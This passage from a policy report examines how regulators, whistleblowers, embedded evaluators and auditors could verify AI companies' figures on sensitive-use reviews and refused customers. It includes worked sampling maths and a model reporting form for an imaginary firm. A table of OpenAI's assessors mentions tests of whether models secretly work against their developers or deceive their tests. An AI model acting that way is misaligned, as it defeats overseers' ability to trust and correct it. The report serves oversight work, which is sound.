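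Even then, the authorities will see only part of the record, because the duties apply only to systems that reach the market or come into use. If a company reviewed 100 lending projects and declined 10, the authorities could inspect the files on the other 90 but would probably find no record of the 10 it declined. The Act also does not require an annual audit of a company's published figures, whereas the Digital Services Act requires one for the largest platforms.

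### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

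Developers must publish a transparency report with each new model, stating its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A developer could therefore comply by saying that it bars the model's use for cyberattacks, without saying how many security firms it refused.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that invented a figure on applicants for a biology model might violate the law, since screening applicants is a way to manage such a risk. The law almost certainly doesn't cover invented figures on police body cameras, even if the cameras led to wrongful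 arrests.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state cannot enforce it yet. As amended, it closely resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office will mainly deal with safety frameworks and incidents, so it is unlikely to collect figures on refused customers.

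Both states regulate the company that trained the model. If Microsoft used an OpenAI model to build software that prioritises patients for a hospital, Microsoft would review the project, but OpenAI would have the legal duties for the model.

### What employees can safely report

Some employees can read the case log without a court order. Whether the law protects them if they disclose a problem depends on their job and what they report.

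SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The Act would not protect a salesperson who reported that colleagues had never submitted a police project for review, because the salesperson does not assess or manage those risks and the danger is not catastrophic.

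California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer broke a law or regulation. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office has a channel for anonymous tips. However, a missed sensitive-use review often breaks only the company's own rules, so an employee who reported one to a regulator or journalist might have no protection under any of these laws.

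American securities law may help if a false figure misled investors. It protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the employee can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected.

### Laws against misleading customers and investors

Ordinary laws against deception can apply to claims about any kind of review. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead customers and affect their decisions. During an investigation, it can demand internal documents such as the case log. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can issue an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

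The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements about facts that matter to investors, as well as half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. Saying nothing at all is safer, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the rule's ban on misleading statements. Microsoft therefore probably took little risk under this rule when it stopped mentioning refusals in its reports. A company would take more risk if it wrote "we turn down projects that fail our review" but had not turned one down for five years.

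The SEC's case against Facebook shows how it might treat a misleading account of misuse. Facebook learned in 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained and misused its users' data. For more than two years afterwards, Facebook told investors only that such misuse might happen. In 2019 it agreed to pay $100 million to settle the charges. An AI company could face similar charges if it described breaches by customers as only a possibility after its staff had found some.

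It would be harder to bring a case over a slightly wrong refusal rate, because few investors would buy or sell shares based on whether the rate was 2 or 3 per cent.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and IBM did not sign, so the accord does not commit them to an outside audit.

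Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

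None of these layers directly concerns which customers a company accepts. An auditor could treat the screening of applicants for a biology model as a control on biological risk and ask to see the applications. A bank's request for lending software would be much harder to fit into the accord.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. The companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards for its controls. The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors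 to finish.

Little else is known about the auditors' work. The White House said only that they would "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Under the accord, their reports go to the board committee, and the companies have announced no joint commitment to publish them. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

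The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers both accounting firms, which might know how to test whether a total is complete, and research groups, which might know how to test whether a model is deceptive. The first arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly involve research groups.

### METR's access at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

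Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the access as a way to assess the risks of building its models. The company also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

METR's first reports after the announcement show that evaluators can be quite independent, but that the public may see little of their evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and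 describe the important ones.

METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A committee of Britain's House of Commons then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Even members of parliament therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

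Redactions would do less damage to a check of review figures, because these are less useful to competitors. But neither of METR's November reports covers such figures. METR examined research at Anthropic, not applications to the Cyber Verification Program or appeals against bans. The evaluators might have access to some of those records, but Anthropic has not announced that anyone will compare the records with its published totals.

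### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access at his company too. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement, and two of the assessors have published their own terms.

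| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Versions of the model, and records of its training, testing and monitoring |
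| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts of earlier runs |

OpenAI says these first assessments cover models "during training and internal use". Decisions about customers' use, such as giving a laboratory access to GPT-Rosalind or turning a company away from OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, fall outside that description.

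#### What OpenAI can withhold or delay

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. OpenAI will not pay them and must approve each of them first. OpenAI will see the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

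Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also tell the public what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether Transluce investigated a question and found no problem, or could not investigate it.

Six people from Apollo Research are to spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

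*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. There would be less reason to delay reporting that a company had miscounted its refusals, since nobody could use that mistake to attack the company.

#### Complaints about access

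NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several safety researchers said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

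Anyone who checked reviews of customers under the same restrictions would struggle to find cases where a salesperson quietly discouraged a customer. Internal messages might be the only record, and the employees most willing to discuss it might not be on the approved list.

The dispute had grown by early December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Whoever is right, the disagreement shows that the exact wording of an assessor's scope matters even after both sides have announced an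 agreement.

### What an ISO certificate confirms

Microsoft has an outside certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The standard covers the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage AI.

To get the certificate, a company must show an independent certification body that it assesses its AI systems' risks and their possible effects on people. It must also keep records, carry out internal audits and correct problems. The certifiers examine samples of the company's records and normally return every year during the certificate's three-year term.

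The auditors may therefore read some of Copilot's impact assessments, and perhaps the file of a sensitive-use review. But their task is to judge whether the management system meets the standard, not to check the number of cases in Microsoft's transparency report. If Microsoft reported 450 submissions and its case log contained 430, the certificate could still be valid.

The certificate also covers only a small part of the review programme. It excludes any separate system that Microsoft builds for a hospital or police force. Microsoft could lose the certificate if it did not correct serious faults found by the certifiers, but it would not have to pay a fine or correct a published total.

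### The powers compared

| Power or arrangement | Documents reached | Publication | Independence | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model documentation and tests; access decisions if they bear on a legal duty | Some summaries by companies | Public regulator | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Files on systems that reach the market, but probably not on declined projects | Limited public registration | National authorities | Generally up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
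| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | Frameworks and model reports | State officials receive reports, but no outside audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Frameworks and model reports | State office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US consumer and securities law | Potentially the case log, during an investigation | Usually only if there is a settlement or lawsuit | Public agencies and courts | Orders, fines or damages, depending on the law |
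| Whistleblower protections | Whatever the employee knows and may lawfully disclose | Depends on who receives the report | Depends on who investigates | Remedies for retaliation, not for a wrong count |
| White House accord | Controls on model safety | No joint commitment to publish | Outside auditor chosen by the company | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal evidence on model risks; no announced check of customer reviews | Yes, with redactions | Non-profit that Anthropic cannot veto | None |
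| Assessors at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and training records; customer reviews outside the stated focus | Yes, with redactions and possible delays | Outside organisations, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Sampled records of the certified product's management system | Certificate | Certification body paid by the company | Loss of the certificate |

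## What would an independent check involve?

Financial auditors already have methods for checking counts like those in companies' reports on sensitive-use reviews. An imaginary AI company, Hawthorn, might report that it decided 450 reviews in 2025 and declined 9 projects, a refusal rate of 2 per cent. An auditor would test whether these figures match Hawthorn's case files (accuracy) and whether the case log includes every project it should (completeness). Outside experts would then have to assess whether the reviewers made sensible decisions (judgement). Hawthorn could do well on any one of these tests and badly on the others.

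### Do the figures match the files?

The auditor starts by counting the entries in the log. If it lists 450 decisions from 2025, including 9 refusals, Hawthorn has copied its totals correctly. But the entries may be wrong, so the auditor compares some of them with the case files, which contain the project team's submission, the reviewers' notes and the signed decision. An entry marked "approved with conditions" is wrong if the signed decision is a refusal or contains no conditions.

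Reading every file would take a long time, so auditors usually draw a sample. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US listed companies, defines sampling as testing less than 100 per cent of the items to evaluate the whole.

To work out how many files to read, suppose that 5 per cent of them are wrong. A file drawn at random then has a 0.95 chance of being right. The chance that two files are both right is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that 59 are all right is:

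0.95<sup>59</sup> = about 0.049

An auditor who checks 59 random files and finds no errors can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of all the files are wrong. If 5 per cent or more were wrong, the auditor would draw 59 correct files less than one time in 20. A sample of 58 would be slightly too small, because the chance of drawing only correct files could be as high as 5.1 per cent.

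This calculation works for a log of any size. Hawthorn has only 450 files, so a sample of 54 would be enough, because each correct file the auditor sets aside leaves any wrong ones as a larger share of the rest. An auditor who expects an occasional slip could plan a sample of 93, which supports the same conclusion if it contains no more than one error. The auditor must choose the files, and Hawthorn must not know in advance which ones.

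A sample of 59 is much less useful for checking the refusal rate. Even if all 59 files are correct, up to 22 of the 450 could be wrong. If those 22 were refusals that Hawthorn had recorded as approvals, it would have declined 31 projects, a refusal rate of 6.9 per cent. The sample would also contain only about one of the nine refusals on average, and there is more than a one-in-four chance that it would contain none.

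The auditor should therefore read all nine refusals and every case Hawthorn recorded as withdrawn, since a refusal could easily be hidden there. Suppose 20 teams or customers withdrew, and three of their files contain an email showing that the reviewers had already refused. The correct figures would then be 12 refusals in 453 decided cases, or 2.6 per cent.

### Which projects are missing from the log?

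The accuracy test can't reveal a project that a salesperson never reported, even if the auditor reads all 450 files, because every file comes from the log. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, from the British audit regulator FRC, defines a population as the entire set of data from which the auditor draws a sample and about which the auditor wants to reach a conclusion. The Australian standard-setter AUASB requires every item in the population to have a chance of selection, but a project missing from the log can't be selected.

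Auditors have the same problem with customers' debts. Asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books may reveal that some amounts are wrong, but the PCAOB warns that this can't be relied on to reveal debts the company never recorded.

To find missing projects, the auditor has to start from records that the reviewing office does not keep, such as contracts, invoices and lists of product launches. The auditor also needs sales records, especially those of deals that fell through, because a project that Hawthorn refused would have no contract or launch.

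Suppose these records list 3,000 AI projects. The auditor draws 300 at random and applies Hawthorn's own criteria to each. Fifty of them should have gone to review, but only 45 are in the log. If the sample is typical and each project needs one review, the auditor can estimate the totals:

50 ÷ 300 × 3,000 = 500 projects that needed a review

5 ÷ 300 × 3,000 = 50 projects missing from the log

The second estimate is rough because it rests on only five projects. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 115.

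The auditor then has to find out what happened to the five. If all 50 missing projects went ahead, Hawthorn refused 9 of 500 eligible projects, or 1.8 per cent. That is almost the same as the published rate, even though 50 sensitive projects had no review. If sales staff quietly turned all 50 away, the company refused 59 of 500, or about 12 per cent.

The contracts and sales records also come from Hawthorn and may have gaps. PCAOB's *AS 1105* tells auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information a company gives them, or the company's controls over it. The auditor could compare the contracts with customer payments, and the list of launches with public announcements. The auditor would probably still miss an idea that an engineer dropped after talking to a colleague.

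The audit must also cover Hawthorn's local offices and subsidiaries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that auditors can be right about the part of a company they examined but wrong about the company as a whole.

### Would other experts have made the same decisions?

Even if its log is complete and accurate, Hawthorn might have approved projects it should have refused. To test this, independent experts review a sample of the cases and make their own decisions. The auditor first removes the outcome and all later correspondence from the files so that Hawthorn's decision doesn't influence the experts.

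A purely random sample would contain too few refusals. The auditor could instead include all nine, along with 51 cases drawn at random from the 441 that Hawthorn allowed. Suppose the experts reach these decisions:

| | Experts would decline | Experts would allow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawthorn declined | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Hawthorn allowed | 4 | 47 | 51 |
| Total | 10 | 50 | 60 |

The experts agree with Hawthorn in 53 of 60 cases, or 88 per cent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because both sides allow most projects and would often agree by chance. If each side had declined the same number of cases but picked them at random, they would still have agreed about 73 per cent of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

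(0.883 − 0.733) ÷ (1 − 0.733) = 0.56

A kappa of 0 means that two sides agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree.

The four projects that only the experts would have declined deserve more attention than the score. At the same rate of four in 51, the experts would have declined about 35 of the 441 projects that Hawthorn allowed. Adding the six refusals they agreed with brings the total to about 41 of the 450 projects, or 9 per cent, compared with the 2 per cent that Hawthorn declined. This estimate is also rough, since the 35 could be as few as 10 or as many as 80.

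Hawthorn's reviewers were not necessarily wrong in those cases. Two experts should decide each case separately. If they disagree with each other as often as they disagree with Hawthorn, the criteria may be vague. The experts should also list the conditions they would impose, since most sensitive-use reviews probably result in conditions.

The experts can judge only what is in the file. If the sales team described a live face recognition system as "visitor management", the experts might approve it for the same reason Hawthorn did.

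### What an auditor's conclusion means

Assurance is an independent accountant's formal conclusion on a company's statement. The international standard ISAE 3000 covers assurance on statements other than past financial results, such as sustainability reports, according to IAS Plus' *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements*. An accountant could probably apply the standard to an AI company's review figures too.

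The standard allows two levels of assurance. According to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), reasonable assurance is the level auditors give on a company's financial statements. Limited assurance provides less confidence.

For limited assurance, an accountant might ask Hawthorn's staff how they compile the figures, check that the totals add up and look into any unusual changes. The accountant would then conclude that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the figures are materially wrong, wording quoted by ISCA, the Singapore accountants' institute. For reasonable assurance, the accountant would have to do much more testing, including samples like those above, and could then say that the figures are correct in all material respects.

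ISCA warns that questions and analysis alone may not be enough for complex businesses such as banks. They probably wouldn't be enough for Hawthorn's log either, because staff can't tell the accountant about projects they have never heard of.

Hawthorn and the accountant should agree beforehand on what counts as a material error. Ten mistakes would hardly matter in a count of 450 reviews but would more than double a count of nine refusals.

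An accountant who gives either level of assurance is not endorsing Hawthorn's decisions, just as EY did not endorse Meta's decisions by checking its figures. An accountant could give reasonable assurance that Hawthorn allowed 441 projects, even if one of them had led to wrongful arrests. The auditor should therefore report the experts' findings separately from the conclusion on the figures.

### Test applications

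Outsiders can also test whether a restricted-access programme's records are complete by applying to it. Suppose 40 organisations apply for Hawthorn's cybersecurity model during the year and give the auditor copies of their forms. The auditor can then check that all 40 appear in Hawthorn's records. If the company had left out a tenth of all applications at random, the chance of finding all 40 would be 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.5 per cent. This test doesn't depend on Hawthorn's own contracts or sales records.

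Test applications can also show whether reviewers treat similar applicants alike. For instance, two firms could send forms that differ only in the applicant's country. Two reviewers might disagree about the same form, so the testers would need dozens of such pairs.

An independent check that used invented firms would be hard to run. The researchers would have to forge the business records and certificates that a programme like Anthropic's Red Team Access can require, or find real firms willing to help. Any tester who got access would have to give it up immediately.

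Brundage and colleagues point out that a company must not know who is testing its controls on customers, because special treatment would undermine the tests. But researchers may have to break the company's terms of use to stay undercover. The paper recommends legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice.

Sensitive-use reviews are less suitable for undercover tests, because an auditor posing as a bank would have to negotiate over a lending system for weeks or months. With a senior executive's consent, the auditor could instead have an employee bring an invented police project to a salesperson and see whether the salesperson reports it.

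### Proving that nobody has changed the log

An auditor needs to know that nobody altered the log before the audit. Hawthorn can provide evidence of this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. One widely used method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however long the file is. The same file always produces the same string, but changing even a comma produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to create a different file that produces the same string.

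Hawthorn could publish the hash of its log on 1 January and keep the log private. In March, the auditor would calculate the hash of the log that Hawthorn handed over. If the two hashes matched, the log would be the same as on 1 January. Such a log is called tamper-evident because changes to its entries can be detected, even though the hash doesn't prevent them.

If Hawthorn published only one hash a year, staff could rewrite entries at any time before 1 January. A monthly hash would leave them much less time. Each month's file could also include the previous month's hash, which would link the files in a chain. Anyone who altered a March entry in June would then have to change the hashes for March, April and May, which Hawthorn had already published. Staff could still correct a mistake by adding a new entry.

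A hash can't show that the log's entries were true or complete. If a reviewer recorded a refusal as a withdrawal, or if nobody reported a project, the log would still match its hash. Hawthorn could even show the auditor a flattering log and keep a separate, candid one for itself.

Brundage and colleagues list tamper-evident logging only under the most demanding kind of audit, where it would cover a company's whole computing infrastructure. Hashing a single case log is far simpler, and a company could start immediately with free software.

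### What researchers and lawmakers have proposed

Several proposals would make it easier to check companies' claims, but none was written mainly for sensitive-use reviews.

#### A common format

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers regularly publish the same kinds of information about their models. Its six principles are drawn from the strengths and weaknesses of social media companies' reports. A company should put the information in one place, structure it clearly, explain its context and show how it calculated its statistics. Outsiders should decide what the reports cover, and every company should use the same format.

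The proposal uses the 100 indicators of the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Governments were asking for much less at the time. Bommasani and colleagues compared six laws, proposals and voluntary codes with the indicators. The EU AI Act overlapped with the most, at 30, and the White House commitments overlapped with seven.

Two of the paper's suggestions would be especially useful for review figures. The first is that a company that withholds an item should leave the empty field in the report and, if possible, explain the omission. Readers would then notice if a company stopped publishing its refusals. The second is that companies should estimate the violations they have missed by examining a random sample, as social media companies do with posts. If Hawthorn inspected 60 of its 262 conditional approvals at random and found 6 breaches, it could estimate that there were about 26 in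 all.

Figures reported in a common format can still be false. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that social media companies rarely give outsiders enough access to validate their reports.

#### Access to usage data

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to share data with outside researchers. AI companies could similarly let approved researchers study how customers use their models. They might find, for example, that a prison with permission to verify prisoners' identities was also scanning visitors. They could also find sensitive projects that never went to review, but usage data would tell them little or nothing about refused customers, who never got to use the product.

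To protect customers' privacy, researchers could run their analysis inside a secure computing environment and take away only the totals. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested one such environment, which protects both the company's and the evaluator's information, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

#### Audits of whole companies

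*Frontier AI Auditing* comes partly from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of the most advanced AI developers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, announced its launch in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that AVERI wants these audits to become "effective and universal".

The paper proposes four levels of assurance, which are separate from the accountants' two. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

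| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One AI system and some internal documents | Differences between the documents and what staff actually do |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems, records of decisions and interviews with staff | Problems outside the sample, and long-running concealment |
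| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of cheating |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only the first level could be achieved immediately. An auditor at that level largely trusts the company's own statements, so they would probably not discover Hawthorn's missing projects. The completeness test above needs at least the second level, at which auditors read decision records and interview staff from several departments.

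The proposed audits focus on misuse of AI, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Applications for a restricted cybersecurity model fit the list because they concern misuse, but a refused lending project may not. A company that wanted an auditor to check all its review figures would therefore have to ask for this specifically.

#### Licensed private verifiers

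Another proposal would have governments license private organisations to check AI systems. Fathom, an American non-profit, campaigns for this idea and explains it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government would set safety standards, competing organisations would verify whether AI systems meet them, and companies that volunteer for verification would gain public trust and more legal certainty.

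California adopted a cautious form of independent checking in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813. The law, as published by GovBuddy, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". Companies do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

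SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. No California law requires Hawthorn to count its refusals, so an audit of that count would probably fall outside the definition.

Other American lawmakers are considering similar schemes. Fathom reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot with up to five verifiers. Virginia's legislature ordered a study of the idea, due by 1 November 2026, including whether the state could license verifiers (Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*).

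Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. The bill would require verification of the most powerful models, and verifiers would report to a federal agency at least twice a year, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published before the bill was introduced. But the bill's standard, as Fathom explains, is whether catastrophic risk is adequately mitigated, so verifiers would have little reason to look at a company's refusal to serve a police force or a bank.

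### Cost, confidentiality and who pays

BSA, the software industry's trade association, has objected that audits are expensive and that the auditing industry is still developing, according to a 2025 California Assembly analysis of AB 1405. In August 2026, BSA also called a separate Californian system for verifiers "premature".

A check of review figures would be cheaper than most of the audits AVERI proposes, because the auditor would not have to test any models. For Hawthorn, suppose the auditor spends two hours on each of up to 88 files in the accuracy test and half an hour on each of the 300 projects in the completeness test. Suppose also that two experts review 60 cases, each spending three hours on every case. The total would be at most 686 hours, or about $274,000 at $400 an hour. A large developer could easily afford this, and a small one could begin with the accuracy test and a monthly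 hash, which would cost far less.

Companies also have good reasons to keep their case logs private, such as protecting customers and letting reviewers write candidly, but an auditor can read a log without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest arrangements that companies already use during mergers. In a "clean room", a few people examine sensitive documents under strict controls and take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. The auditor would then publish only the conclusion and the reasons for it.

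Some risk of leaks would remain, particularly if one firm audited several competitors. A company could reduce the risk of losing legal privilege by keeping its lawyers' advice in a separate file from the decision and the main reason for it.

The most serious objection is that auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit may go easy on it to keep its business. Brundage and colleagues say such "rubber stamping" occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. SB 813 lets verifiers accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the results. But a company could still decline to rehire a verifier that gave it an unfavourable report.

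Safeguards from financial auditing would help. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company, audit firms could not depend too heavily on one client, and staff would have to wait before moving between the audit firm and the company. A stronger safeguard would be for someone other than the company to pay for the audit, such as an insurer, a regulator or an industry-wide fund. Brundage and colleagues require outside payment at their third level and above, but they do not recommend a particular method because there is little evidence on which works best.

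Auditors who take no payment from a company are still not fully independent if the company can refuse to let them back in. For example, OpenAI does not pay Transluce for its assessment, but Transluce needs OpenAI's permission to carry it out. A law guaranteeing access would make auditors more independent than changing who pays them would.

### A model reporting form

Hawthorn could publish its figures and the results of the audit on one page. The form below follows the cases from submission to outcome, so readers can check the arithmetic. It covers only sensitive-use reviews, because applications for restricted models need a separate form.

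| Item | Hawthorn's entry |
|---|---|
| Period and unit | 1 January to 31 December 2025; one case per project |
| Cases open at the start | 25 |
| Submitted during the year | 510 |
| Removed at screening | 35 not sensitive; 14 prohibited by a fixed rule |
| Withdrawn before a decision | 20 |
| Still open at the end | 16 |
| **Decided** | **450** |
| Approved as submitted | 118 |
| Approved with conditions | 262 |
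| Changed, then allowed | 61 |
| Declined | 9 |
| Refusal rate | 2.0% (9 of 450); 6.2% if all withdrawals count as refusals (29 of 470) |
| Main reasons for refusal | Threat to people's rights, 4; unreliable technology, 3; no clear legal basis, 2 |
| Whose projects | Hawthorn's own: 310 decided, 2 declined. Private customers': 110 decided, 4 declined. Governments': 30 decided, 3 declined |
| Compliance with conditions | 60 approvals inspected at random; 6 breaches |
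| Exceptions to fixed rules | 2, both included under "approved with conditions" |
| Later reversals | 1 refusal, after 4 appeals; 3 approvals cancelled |
| Information withheld | Refusals by country, because they could identify customers |
| Changes since the last report | None in definitions or period |
| Record of the log | Hash published every month |
| Accuracy test | No errors in 59 random files, or in the files of all refusals and withdrawals |
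| Completeness test | 5 of 50 eligible projects missing from the log; estimated total 50 (plausible range 15 to 115) |
| Judgement test | Experts agreed with Hawthorn in 53 of 60 cases (kappa 0.56) |
| Auditor's conclusion | Reasonable assurance that the figures match the log; the log itself is incomplete |
| Who paid the auditor | Hawthorn, with a fee that did not depend on the result |
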